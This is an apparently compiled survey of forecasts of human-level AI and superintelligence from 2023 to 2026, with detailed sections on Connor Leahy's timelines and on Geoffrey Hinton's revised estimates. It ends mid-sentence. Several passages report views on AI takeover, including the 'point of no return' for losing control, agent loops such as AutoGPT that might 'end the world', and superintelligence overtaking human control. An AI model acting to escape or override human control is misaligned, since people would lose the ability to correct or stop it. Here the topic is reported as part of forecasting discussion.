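# Forecasts of human-level AI by researchers and public figures, from 2023 to 2026

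## What a forecast of human-level AI says

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually human level. In 2023, soon after chatbots had brought AI to a wide public, many people offered one, including heads of AI companies, founders of safety groups, prize-winning computer scientists, sceptics, and thousands of researchers who answered surveys. Their dates ranged from a few years away to a century. The dates differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology is moving, and partly because they are forecasting different things or mean different things by a date.

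A complete forecast includes an event, a probability, a date, and the conditions under which it holds. "A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035, provided nobody halts development" has all four. A newspaper headline usually has room for only the event and the date, so the reader has to guess the probability and the conditions.

### The event

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The term was introduced without an agreed test for whether an AI qualifies as AGI.

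OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including one from a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, requires only that a system perform like the median human on most cognitive tasks.

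In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead define AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, taken from psychological tests for people, and score OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. They warn that the scores, which predate the models of 2026, do not directly predict automation.

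These thresholds for AGI differ widely. A system as good as the median person at everything would be AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition, but it would not outperform surgeons or tax lawyers at their own work, which would be closer to the standard in OpenAI's charter. Two people can therefore agree on what future machines will be able to do, and when, but still give different dates for AGI.

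Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A petition against building it, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology.

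Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers use the newer term, recursive self-improvement, in different ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, and by that definition it has already begun.

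How strong this feedback is matters a good deal for timelines, since it helps to set the gap between the date of AGI and the date of superintelligence. A common model, which Ord examines, ties the speed of improvement to the capability already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, and k and r are constants. Capability grows more slowly than an exponential if r is below 1, grows exponentially if r is 1, and goes to infinity at a finite date if r is above 1. In one version of the model, A is the efficiency of AI researchers, computing power is fixed, and r = 1 + λ − β. The term λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers who work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In this version, capability goes to infinity at a finite date only if λ is larger than β.

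*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought unquestionable, may not follow if returns diminish or a bottleneck interrupts the loop. Ord adds the physical constraint that each generation of AI takes time to build, and that time would have to shrink towards zero for the curve to become vertical. He doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite capability. The useful question is how far up the curve the model stays accurate before something stops the growth.

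### Existence, deployment and the point of no return

Even when forecasters agree on what counts as human-level AI, their dates can refer to different moments. Some system has the capability first, probably inside the company that built it. Products and workplaces use it later, and measurable effects on jobs or productivity may take longer still. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it). They point out that a computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. In American factories, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but that delay is weak evidence of how long AI's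 effects will take, because software spreads much faster than wiring.

For people worried about losing control of AI, the date that matters may come before any of these. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues for watching the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals will soon have their own, and there is too little time to persuade them to stop. The outcome is then settled before any machine is in charge. He allows that people's influence over the risk could also decline gradually over years, with no single day when it is lost.

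Forecasters sometimes conflate the arrival of AGI with the point of no return. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. He now leads the AI Futures Project, whose *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists that forecast among his past median dates for AGI, although by his own argument the two can be years apart.

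### One belief, four headlines

A hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2023 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 12. Her forecast is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This shape suits waiting times because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of long waits.

Those two answers determine the whole curve. Its spread, σ, is ln(12/5) divided by 1.28, or about 0.68, where 1.28 is the distance in standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 10% point. The mode, or most likely date, is 12 × e^(−σ²) years away, about 7.5. The mean, or probability-weighted average date, is 12 × e^(σ²/2) years away, about 15. Her probability that human-level AI has arrived reaches 90% after about 29 years, around 2052.

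| Truthful headline | What it reports | Years from 2023 | Her chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI could come by 2028" | Early tail | 5 | 10% |
| "AGI most likely around 2030" | Mode | 7.5 | 25% |
| "Even odds of AGI by 2035" | Median | 12 | 50% |
| "Average forecast for AGI: 2038" | Mean | 15 | 63% |

She thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by around 2030, and she gives even the most likely year only about a 6% chance, although "most likely around 2030" sounds like the firmest of the four statements. Someone who reads "around 2030" one year and "by 2035" the next will think she has pushed her forecast back five years, even though it hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project complained of similar confusion in January 2026. Several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with the date its new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can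 differ from the median date itself. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

A median also moves later as time passes without AGI. If five years go by and the invented forecaster learns nothing else, she has to rule out those years, and her median moves from 2035 to about 2036.

Which number to use depends on the purpose. The median is right for a bet at even odds. Someone preparing for a disaster cares more about the small chance that AGI arrives very early. *Shortening Timelines*, a forum post, therefore distinguishes the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving from the last date at which its chance is still insignificant. A little more probability on very late dates can shift the mean by years.

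Survey results also depend on the judgments analysts make at each step of processing the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts take a few pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fit a continuous curve to them, and then combine the curves. If an analyst drew a different curve through the invented forecaster's two answers, her 10% and 50% dates would stay the same, but her mode and mean could change.

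Forecasts can also depend on conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a recent set of dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", in a passage that the newsletter thezvi reproduces. Suppose the invented forecaster's 50% by 2035 has the same condition, and she sees a 20% chance of a halt long enough to rule AGI out before then. Her overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If the halt does happen, nobody can score the original forecast as right or wrong. Other conditions often go unstated, but Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that investment and technical improvement continue, though AI research has been through slumps before and could enter another.

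### Two ways of arriving at a date

A forecaster can reach a date by reasoning from how AI works. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly trends: the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together these give roughly elevenfold growth a year in effective computing power, which they round down to tenfold. The hard step is estimating how much this growth improves AI's abilities. Progress is steady if each equal gain in ability requires ten times more computing than the last, but exponential if ability rises in proportion to computing.

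Forecasts based on computing power are sensitive to their inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when enough computing power would be available to train a transformative AI, using the human brain as one of her reference points. Sarma and colleagues put her median at around 2050, and report that analyses using the same approach with updated trend data now give central estimates around 2030.

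The other way to judge a forecast is to look at how similar predictions have fared. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of past forecasts, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were speaking. The data were limited, but the pattern is still a reason to discount a confident "twenty years", since earlier forecasters said much the same and were wrong. It can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. If AGI ever arrives, the people who said "twenty years" two decades earlier will have been right, though their reasoning may have been no better than their predecessors'.

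Forecasters can also learn from their own record. In 2021 Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, had a median forecast of about 2060. His rule of thumb that people drawn to AI safety tend towards short timelines had made him wary of early dates. In July 2022 he moved his median to about 2050 because his short-range forecasts had "badly underestimated progress" on two standard tests of AI models, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. Most people who gave dates in 2023 combined the two kinds of reasoning, but they seldom said how much weight they gave each.

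### Early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when few people outside the field had tried such technology. Two months later Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) had more trust in a press figure of over 30 million, which came from people who knew the numbers.

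Specialist forecasters had already made predictions about various events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that at the end of October 2022, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. It also reports that a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, saw about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. It defined AGI as a system able to pass as human before judges doing their best to unmask it, when compared with a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. ChatGPT was released between the superforecasters' estimate and Samotsvety's, and the two groups were forecasting different events, but neither fact seems enough to explain such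 a large gap.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, Leong (2023) noted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the site's median forecasts had moved earlier, to a little over two years away for weak AGI and about ten for AGI. Leong added that these were forecasts of when AGI would become publicly known, which could be after it first existed.

Until then, such numbers had circulated mainly on forums devoted to AI safety and forecasting. Now news outlets, including the technology site The Decoder, reported Metaculus's AGI dates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leong's post responded to the argument that insiders should have seen this coming because they had used GPT-3 three years earlier. The commenter said most people didn't see it coming until the models were released publicly, because before they could try the models themselves, news about AGI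 sounded just like the hype about crypto scams.

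## Connor Leahy's estimate of January 2023

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, an online community devoted to large language models, and then started Conjecture, a London company that worked on keeping AI under human control. In *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview released on 19 January, he gave what he called his "joke timeline": a 30% chance of AGI in the next four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. He also gave a 1% chance that AGI already existed and nobody had noticed. He had already seen GPT-4, which was released two months later.

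Leahy used the word "joke" to warn that the estimate was not a calculation. He said he didn't really know when AGI would come, that he had only a "folk theory" of intelligence, and that predicting intelligence was "kind of a fool's errand". He still based decisions on the figures. In 2022 he had said that Conjecture was fully committed to five-year timelines. He argued that even a 30% chance justified this, because a five-year timeline required a lot of work that nobody was doing.

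### What he meant by AGI

Leahy briefly defined AGI as AI that has the thing humans have and chimpanzees don't. He gave a longer definition in response to an objection he attributed to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, that AGI is a bad concept because no system can do everything. Leahy replied that an AGI wouldn't need to match AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Instead, it would invent, build and use AlphaFold when it encountered the protein-folding problem.

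Leahy sometimes defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can learn any task to human level or above with a reasonable amount of computing and effort. He enjoyed arguing that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 already met this definition. Most office work, he said, amounts to turning one sequence of text into another, and GPT-3 could learn most such tasks from enough labelled examples, though he conceded that there were many it hadn't learned. He dropped the looser definition for the interview because people complained about it. He attributed their complaints to hindsight, because he thought most people would have called GPT-3 AGI if he had described its abilities to them before it existed.

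Leahy's timeline only makes sense under the strict definition, since by the looser one AGI had more or less arrived in 2020. The 1% is harder to interpret than his other three figures because it is about what someone could have made with existing technology, while the others are about when someone will actually make AGI. He explained the 1% by imagining aliens with a good theory of intelligence who look at GPT-3, spot a mistake in how people put it together, and turn it into AGI with a few corrections.

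The AlphaFold test also requires a lot of judgment to apply, because Leahy didn't say how long the system could take, how much human help it could have, or whether one invention of that size would be enough.

### From cumulative odds to yearly chances

Leahy's figures are cumulative, so they don't directly show whether he thought AGI was becoming more likely with each passing year. To find out, take the middle of his "four or five years", which is mid-2027, 4.5 years after the interview. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same number h in every year until then, the chance that it still hasn't arrived falls to 70% when

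(1 − h)^4.5 = 0.70

which makes h about 7.6%. After mid-2027, the result depends on which of his two median dates he meant. For AGI to be as likely as not by the start of 2030, the chance that it hasn't arrived has to fall from 70% to 50% in two and a half years. If the date is 2035, that fall can take seven and a half years.

| Period | Yearly chance if the median is 2030 | Yearly chance if the median is 2035 |
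|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to mid-2027 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Mid-2027 to the median date | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| Median date to 2100 | 5.4% | 5.8% |

A constant yearly chance of 7.6% would give a cumulative chance of 50% by the autumn of 2031. If Leahy's median was 2030, he must have expected the yearly chance to rise in the late 2020s, and if it was 2035, he must have expected it to fall. Either expectation is reasonable, since the chance could rise as the field continues to gain money, researchers and computing power, or fall because several more years of failed effort would mean the missing pieces are probably harder to find than they looked.

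Rounding doesn't explain the difference. If "four or five years" means exactly four, the early rate is 8.5% a year, and if it means five, the rate is 6.9%. In either case, the yearly chance later falls by a third to a half with a median of 2035. With a median of 2030 it rises, unless Leahy meant four years and the end of 2030, in which case it stays at a little over 8%. He was talking off the cuff and probably never calculated these rates, which differ more than the five-year gap between the two dates suggests.

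### Surprised in one direction

Leahy's main reason for expecting AGI soon was that advances had repeatedly come earlier than he had been sure they would. AI had also gone on to do things he had pointed to as beyond its abilities. Around 2019 he decided he was "updating all the way". He justified this with conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability which says that if you can already tell how future evidence will change your belief, you should change it now.

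The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. She thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's models will impress her and raise her estimate to 30%, and a 20% chance that they will disappoint her and lower it to 10%. The weighted average is 26%, so her 20% is inconsistent with her own expectations, and she should raise it to 26% now.

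The rule doesn't justify raising her estimate to 30%, let alone higher. Once she is at 26%, she still expects to be impressed four times out of five, but that would add only 4 points, while a disappointment would subtract 16. A rational forecaster can therefore make many small revisions in the same direction, as long as a rare disappointment would cause a large one in the other. A run of upward revisions doesn't by itself prove that someone's estimates were biased.

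Leahy, however, described being sure that certain things would take a long time when they didn't, a worse error than a run of small revisions. This is good evidence of a bias, which a forecaster should correct, but "all the way" doesn't specify how large the correction should be. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), a German interview whose contents place it in mid-2026, he recalled that he had expected AI to become a problem around 2040, until OpenAI's GPT-2 changed his mind in 2019. If the advances he had tried to predict came in half the time he allowed, the natural correction would be to halve the 21 years that remained in 2019, which gives a date around 2030. That is close to the median he gave in 2023, although he never said he got there this way. If the advances came in three-quarters of the time, the same method gives about 2035.

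Leahy did not list the predictions he had got wrong, so nobody else can work out which fraction is right. His surprises also may not have been independent. If he had underestimated how much language models improve with size, that one mistake could have made him wrong about GPT-2, GPT-3 and a dozen particular skills, and he would need to correct for it only once. He was also surprised by how soon AI reached various milestones, but getting from those milestones to a system that invents AlphaFold requires a further argument. Eli Lifland corrected an error in the same direction in 2022, but he moved his median by only ten years, which left it 15 to 20 years later than Leahy's.

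### Jumps, missing insights and a model he withheld

Leahy also argued from prehistory. He said a human brain is basically a chimpanzee's brain with more neurons. But anatomically modern humans made hand axes for something like 70,000 years before art and new kinds of tools appeared quite suddenly, with no visible change in their skeletons. He thought the cause might have been culture, meaning ideas that spread between people far faster than genes do. He expected AI to catch up quickly because it is software and can take in all of human culture as training data.

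Leahy called this "wild speculation" and added that one odd rock dug up in Africa could overturn the archaeology. Even if he was right about the past, the burst took around 10,000 years by his own account. The story supports the idea that abilities can jump without a change in hardware, but it can't be used to predict the decade of the next jump.

Leahy also argued from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training to its average error in predicting text. That error falls smoothly as models grow, but he pointed out that performance on a particular task can stay near zero and then shoot up. He described the smooth curve as the sum of thousands or millions of S-shaped ones, each for a different skill, and said that no theory predicts at what size a model will learn a given task. He took the jumps as a reason to distrust forecasts that extend a smooth trend. That is fair,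 but the jumps don't favour an early date over a late one. If he is right, forecasters should be less certain in both directions, since the skills AGI still needs might appear with the next model or might require one a thousand times larger.

Leahy claimed that "two to five insights" stood between existing AI and AGI in the strict sense. He expected each to be about as hard as inventing the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that the GPT models use. He thought people could find all five in a single year if they searched in the right direction, but that it could take longer because science was inefficient.

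If insights as big as the transformer turn up at random, at a steady average rate, Leahy's 30% chance of having all the missing ones by mid-2027 implies about one every four years if two are missing, and about one every fifteen months if five are. Leahy didn't list any others of that size, so it's hard to say which rate the history of the field supports. One every four years seems plausible, but one every fifteen months would be much faster than progress in the five and a half years between the transformer and January 2023, unless several other advances from those years also count.

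The same assumption fits Leahy's 2030 much better than his 2035. If AGI needs several more insights, they are unlikely to all arrive in the early years, so the yearly chance of AGI starts low and rises. With two insights missing, the median is the end of 2029. With five missing, and the faster rate needed to keep the 30%, it is autumn 2028. To get a median of 2035, he would have to be unsure how many insights are missing or how fast they come, so that each year without AGI made him more pessimistic about both.

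Leahy wouldn't say which insights he thought AI still lacked, because he believed that publishing a recipe for AGI would be dangerous if he happened to be right. He also said that if he had a reliable way to tell how close a system was to AGI, he probably shouldn't share it, because developers would use it as a guide. Because he didn't name the missing insights, listeners can't check how many there are. He said that he was probably wrong about what was missing, since everyone in the field thinks they know how to build AGI.

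### Inside information and the market objection

The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked Leahy whether he was betting against the stock market. Investors are often good at pricing assets, so if AGI had a real chance of arriving within five years, shouldn't AI companies be worth more, and the companies they threatened worth less?

Leahy answered that a market is only efficient relative to what a person knows. He imagined a chief executive's assistant who learns that her boss has just died of a heart attack. The share price won't reflect the death until somebody trades on the news. Leahy thought he was in the assistant's position, and gave GPT-4 as an example of something he knew about and the market didn't. He also doubted that AI companies deserved a higher price, since they might kill everyone, and that markets would survive AGI long enough to pay him. If they did, he reckoned he could make a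 trillion dollars on options.

The same month, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish published an essay on AGI and interest rates, with a version of the objection that gets around some of these replies. It uses a standard relation from economics:

r = ρ + m + θg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is people's impatience to have things now, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. People have less reason to save if AGI will make everyone richer later, which raises g, or kill everyone before they can spend the money, which raises m. Either prospect should raise interest rates. The essay argued that long-term real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

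If AGI has a 7.6% chance of arriving each year and a 50% chance of causing extinction when it does, as Leahy's figures imply, the risk of extinction alone should add 3.8 percentage points to the real interest rate. Long-dated US government bonds were then paying less than 2% in total after inflation.

His point that AI companies might deserve a lower share price doesn't apply here, because interest rates should rise whether AGI turns out well or badly. His point about not living to collect is also weak, since a person who expects the world to end can borrow now and spend the money beforehand. The example of the dead chief executive is a better defence. Interest rates reflect the beliefs of the people who hold most of the money, and one man's views can't move them. Low rates in January 2023 are good evidence that most investors weren't expecting AGI. They are good evidence that AGI was far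 off only if those investors had looked into the question, and there's not much reason to think they had.

The defence implies that prices should move once the evidence is obvious to everyone. Forecasts on Metaculus did move. By April 2023, the month after GPT-4's release, the median forecast for strong AGI was 2031, nine years earlier than in October 2022. Some of that shift may have been due to ChatGPT. Leahy argued in the Everlast AI interview that the valuations of companies like Anthropic only make sense if their AI replaces workers altogether, and that investors believe it will. If that's right, share prices now reflect something like his view.

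Share prices are an imprecise measure of this, though. An investor might pay a lot for a company that has a one-in-ten chance of automating most office work, and nobody could work out the odds or the date from the price. The interest-rate argument is more direct in theory, but government borrowing and central banks also move long-term rates, so it would be hard to attribute a rise to expectations of AGI.

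Docker also asked whether forecasting sites were a bubble, since people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to use them. Leahy thought that rational people came to expect AGI soon because they had investigated AI. He offered no test to separate the two explanations. The superforecasters of October 2022 don't fit his explanation well, since they had considered the question and still estimated a probability of about 1% for 2030.

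When Docker proposed a wager, Leahy said he would happily make predictions about GPT-4 and GPT-5, and would probably accept a set of bets if somebody else wrote them. He didn't care enough about changing people's minds to write them himself. A few precise predictions about GPT-5 would have been useful, because anyone could have checked them years before his main forecast can be checked.

### Conjecture's posts and a later interview

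Leahy's company, Conjecture, published a similar forecast a month later, on 18 February. *AGI in sight* (2023) claims a "significant probability" of AGI in less than five years but gives no figure, so the phrase could mean Leahy's 30%, or 10%, or 60%. Its writers argued that they couldn't think of any obstacle that would survive more than six months of real effort to remove it. They invited readers who disagreed to say so in the comments, but not to name the obstacles. They also warned readers to treat the post as biased, since its writers worked at Conjecture.

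If each obstacle really takes six months, 30% looks too low, because even five obstacles tackled one after another would take only two and a half years. The 30% can still be right if developers waste a lot of time, as Leahy thought they did, or if there are obstacles that nobody at Conjecture had "in mind". Unforeseen obstacles are a common reason for projects to run late.

Conjecture's staff seem to have been less sure than the post suggests. In April 2023 the company surveyed them, and 18 people answered a question about the date of AGI, using Metaculus's definition. Conjecture (2023) published the results in May. Each respondent's median fell between 2027 and 2035, and most chose 2030 or 2035, the same two dates that Leahy had offered as alternatives. The write-up suggests that the Metaculus median of 2031 may have influenced the answers, because respondents submitted them through the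 site's form. Respondents disagreed much more about the year by which they were 75% sure that AGI would exist, with answers from 2029 to 2300 and a median of 2039.

In June 2023, discussing how soon the danger might come in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy gave no date and said only that it was "not a thing of 100 years from now". By then he was worried about AutoGPT, a program that runs GPT-4 in a loop. The model lists steps towards a goal, carries out the first one, for instance with a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Leahy said he expected systems of this type to end the world. He thought the existing ones were too weak to be dangerous, but that developing them into dangerous ones was "just engineering at this point".

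The two interviews don't establish that Leahy's count of missing insights fell from between two and five to zero in five months, because a system can be dangerous without being able to invent AlphaFold. He may have shortened his timeline in those months, or he may have been talking about a different event. He gave no new probability that would show which.

A few minutes after Leahy gave his timeline, Docker asked him the market question using a different figure, "say 25% probability" within five years. That works out to 5.6% a year, whereas Leahy's own figures imply 7.6%. Docker was only setting up an example and Leahy didn't correct him, but anyone who started listening at that point would come away with the wrong forecast. Listeners could just as easily misremember "two to five insights" as two to five years, which would be a far more aggressive forecast than the one Leahy gave.

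### What he said in 2026

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to the Modern CTO Podcast, and then became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence. He told Everlast AI that he shut Conjecture down because there wasn't enough money for safety research. The transcript's website dates that interview to October 2025, but he and the interviewer discuss Mythos and Fable, Anthropic models from 2026.

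The video's German title presents Leahy as saying "we still have 18 months", but his statement in the transcript is more conditional. The interviewer asked him when it would be too late to act, and suggested that the point of no return might be recursive self-improvement. Leahy said that recursive self-improvement was very close but could turn out to be slow, in which case "it's not over yet". If it was as fast as he expected, it would probably be the point of no return, and he thought this was "quite possible" within the next 18 months.

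IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, an undated article about another interview, has a headline that matches its text even less closely. The year 2027 doesn't appear in the body, which reports Leahy's view that superintelligence could follow AGI surprisingly quickly and his comparison of people facing a superintelligence to ants trying to predict what humans will do.

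In the Everlast AI interview, Leahy defined superintelligence as fully autonomous AI that is more competent than all of humanity combined, at everything. He said that most experts he talks to think it possible within five years, and that he thought it was "probably the earlier half", which would mean by about the end of 2028. He may have meant that superintelligence will probably exist by then, or only that it will probably be possible. If he meant that it will exist, his timeline has become much shorter since 2023, when he gave even odds of a far weaker system by 2030 or 2035. The experts he talks to are unusual, since large surveys of AI researchers have produced much later median dates.

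Leahy holds such numbers loosely. When asked in the interview about a pause in AI development, he said it might already be too late for one to help, and put the chance of that at 30 to 40%. In the same answer he lowered it to 20%, then to 10 to 20%, and finally to about 10%, so any of these figures could be accurately quoted as his.

In 2022, before he joined ControlAI, Leahy was already giving a 30% chance within five years, so his short timeline can't have come from its campaign for a ban. A campaigner for a ban does have a reason to favour early dates, just as a company selling AI chips has a reason to play down the danger. Leahy makes the point about chips himself, comparing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the head of an oil company who denies climate change.

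None of the periods covered by his 2023 forecasts had ended by October 2026. The 30% estimate runs to January 2027 if he meant four years and to January 2028 if he meant five, while Conjecture's "less than 5 years" runs to February 2028. A 7.6% chance per year implies about a 25% chance of AGI by October 2026, and a 1% chance per year implies about 4%. If AGI had not arrived by then, that would favour the slower forecast by only about 1.3 to 1, enough to move someone evenly split between the two to 56% for the slower one. AI's progress since 2023 is much stronger evidence than the fact that AGI has not arrived.

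Leahy said in 2026 that the newest models were getting closer to superintelligence, but he didn't claim that any of them met his AlphaFold test. If nothing has met it by January 2028, that won't refute his 30% estimate, because he gave that outcome a 70% chance.

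## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio revise their estimates

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had thought AGI was decades away, but in 2023 both said publicly that they had changed their minds. The two computer scientists did much of the work that made modern neural networks possible. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI. Hinton also won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

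### Hinton's dates

In a March 2023 interview with CBS, Hinton, who still worked at Google, said that until quite recently he had thought "general purpose AI" was 20 to 50 years away, but that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. When the interviewer suggested five years, he said he wouldn't completely rule it out.

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. He told the paper he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. Two days later he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years on Twitter, "but without much confidence".

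Hinton first gave his old estimate as 20 to 50 years, then five weeks later as at least 30 to 50. He may have had a harder test in mind the second time, since an AI could be general-purpose before it was smarter than people. He may also have been remembering an earlier period. A forecast of 30 to 50 years made in 2013, for example, would mean 2043 to 2063, which was 20 to 40 years away by 2023. Hinton didn't say when he had held either view, so it's hard to tell how much his estimate changed. An opinion article in VentureBeat pairs the old estimate he gave the New York Times with the new one he gave CBS, a combination he didn't give in either interview.

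CBS interviewed Hinton again in April 2025. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that he now expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less". That put his range at 2029 to 2044, a year later than his May 2023 range of 2028 to 2043, although PPC Land calls the new forecast a significant acceleration. The "good chance" by 2035 doesn't change much either, because 2035 was already near the middle of the 2023 range. Oddly, he also said in the interview that AI had developed faster than he expected. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports the ten-year figure from the same interview as a forecast of AGI, which could arrive well before superintelligence.

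In November 2026 Hinton said he had been telling people that AI becoming smarter than them "might happen within 10 years". He was contrasting his own warnings with the 18 months he had heard from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), which quotes the remark, also reproduces a social media post that changes it to "we have 10 years". Unlike Hinton's remark, the post rules out an earlier arrival.

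| When he spoke | Event | View he said he used to hold | New view | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | AGI or superintelligence, depending on the report | None given | 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044, with a good chance by 2035 |
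| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | None given | Might happen within 10 years | Possibly by 2036 |

If Hinton had simply repeated "5 to 20 years" in April 2025, he would have been giving a different forecast, for 2030 to 2045. A forecaster can consistently use the same words every year only if she thinks the chance of AGI is the same in every year, so that waiting tells her nothing about how much longer she has to wait. With a constant yearly rate h, the probability that AGI arrives between 5 and 20 years from now is

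e^(−5h) − e^(−20h)

This probability peaks at 47%, when h is about 9% a year. Anyone who repeats "5 to 20 years" every year with more confidence than that must be getting more pessimistic about the pace of AI or forgetting to update the range. Hinton gave no probability for his range, and "without much confidence" could mean less than 47%.

Hinton has also given figures for other events, which are easy to mistake for arrival dates. In an October 2026 interview, he said there might be only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). That is compatible with superintelligence arriving in ten years if the preparations take most of a decade to work. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports his view that it will be clear within a decade, or perhaps sooner, whether humanity can manage the dangers.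 La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years.

His own timeline seems to have shortened in the autumn of 2026. In an interview on the American television programme Firing Line, translated into Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he said he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but people inside the big technology companies had since told him they feared it within the next few years. His earlier estimate is probably the one he had held since 2023, rather than the one he gave up when he left Google. An agency report on the same programme in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) gives his new estimate as three to ten years, although its headline mentions only three. Field (2026), in *‘Sock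 puppets’*, also reports that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

### Copies that share what they learn

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model, and that the way to improve the models was to find out how the brain learned. In early 2023 he decided that the models might already have a better learning method than the brain, partly because they can be copied.

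A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. On digital hardware, two machines with the same weights compute the same thing. A company can therefore run 10,000 copies of a network and give each one different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to reduce its errors, the copies average those changes, and all of them apply the average:

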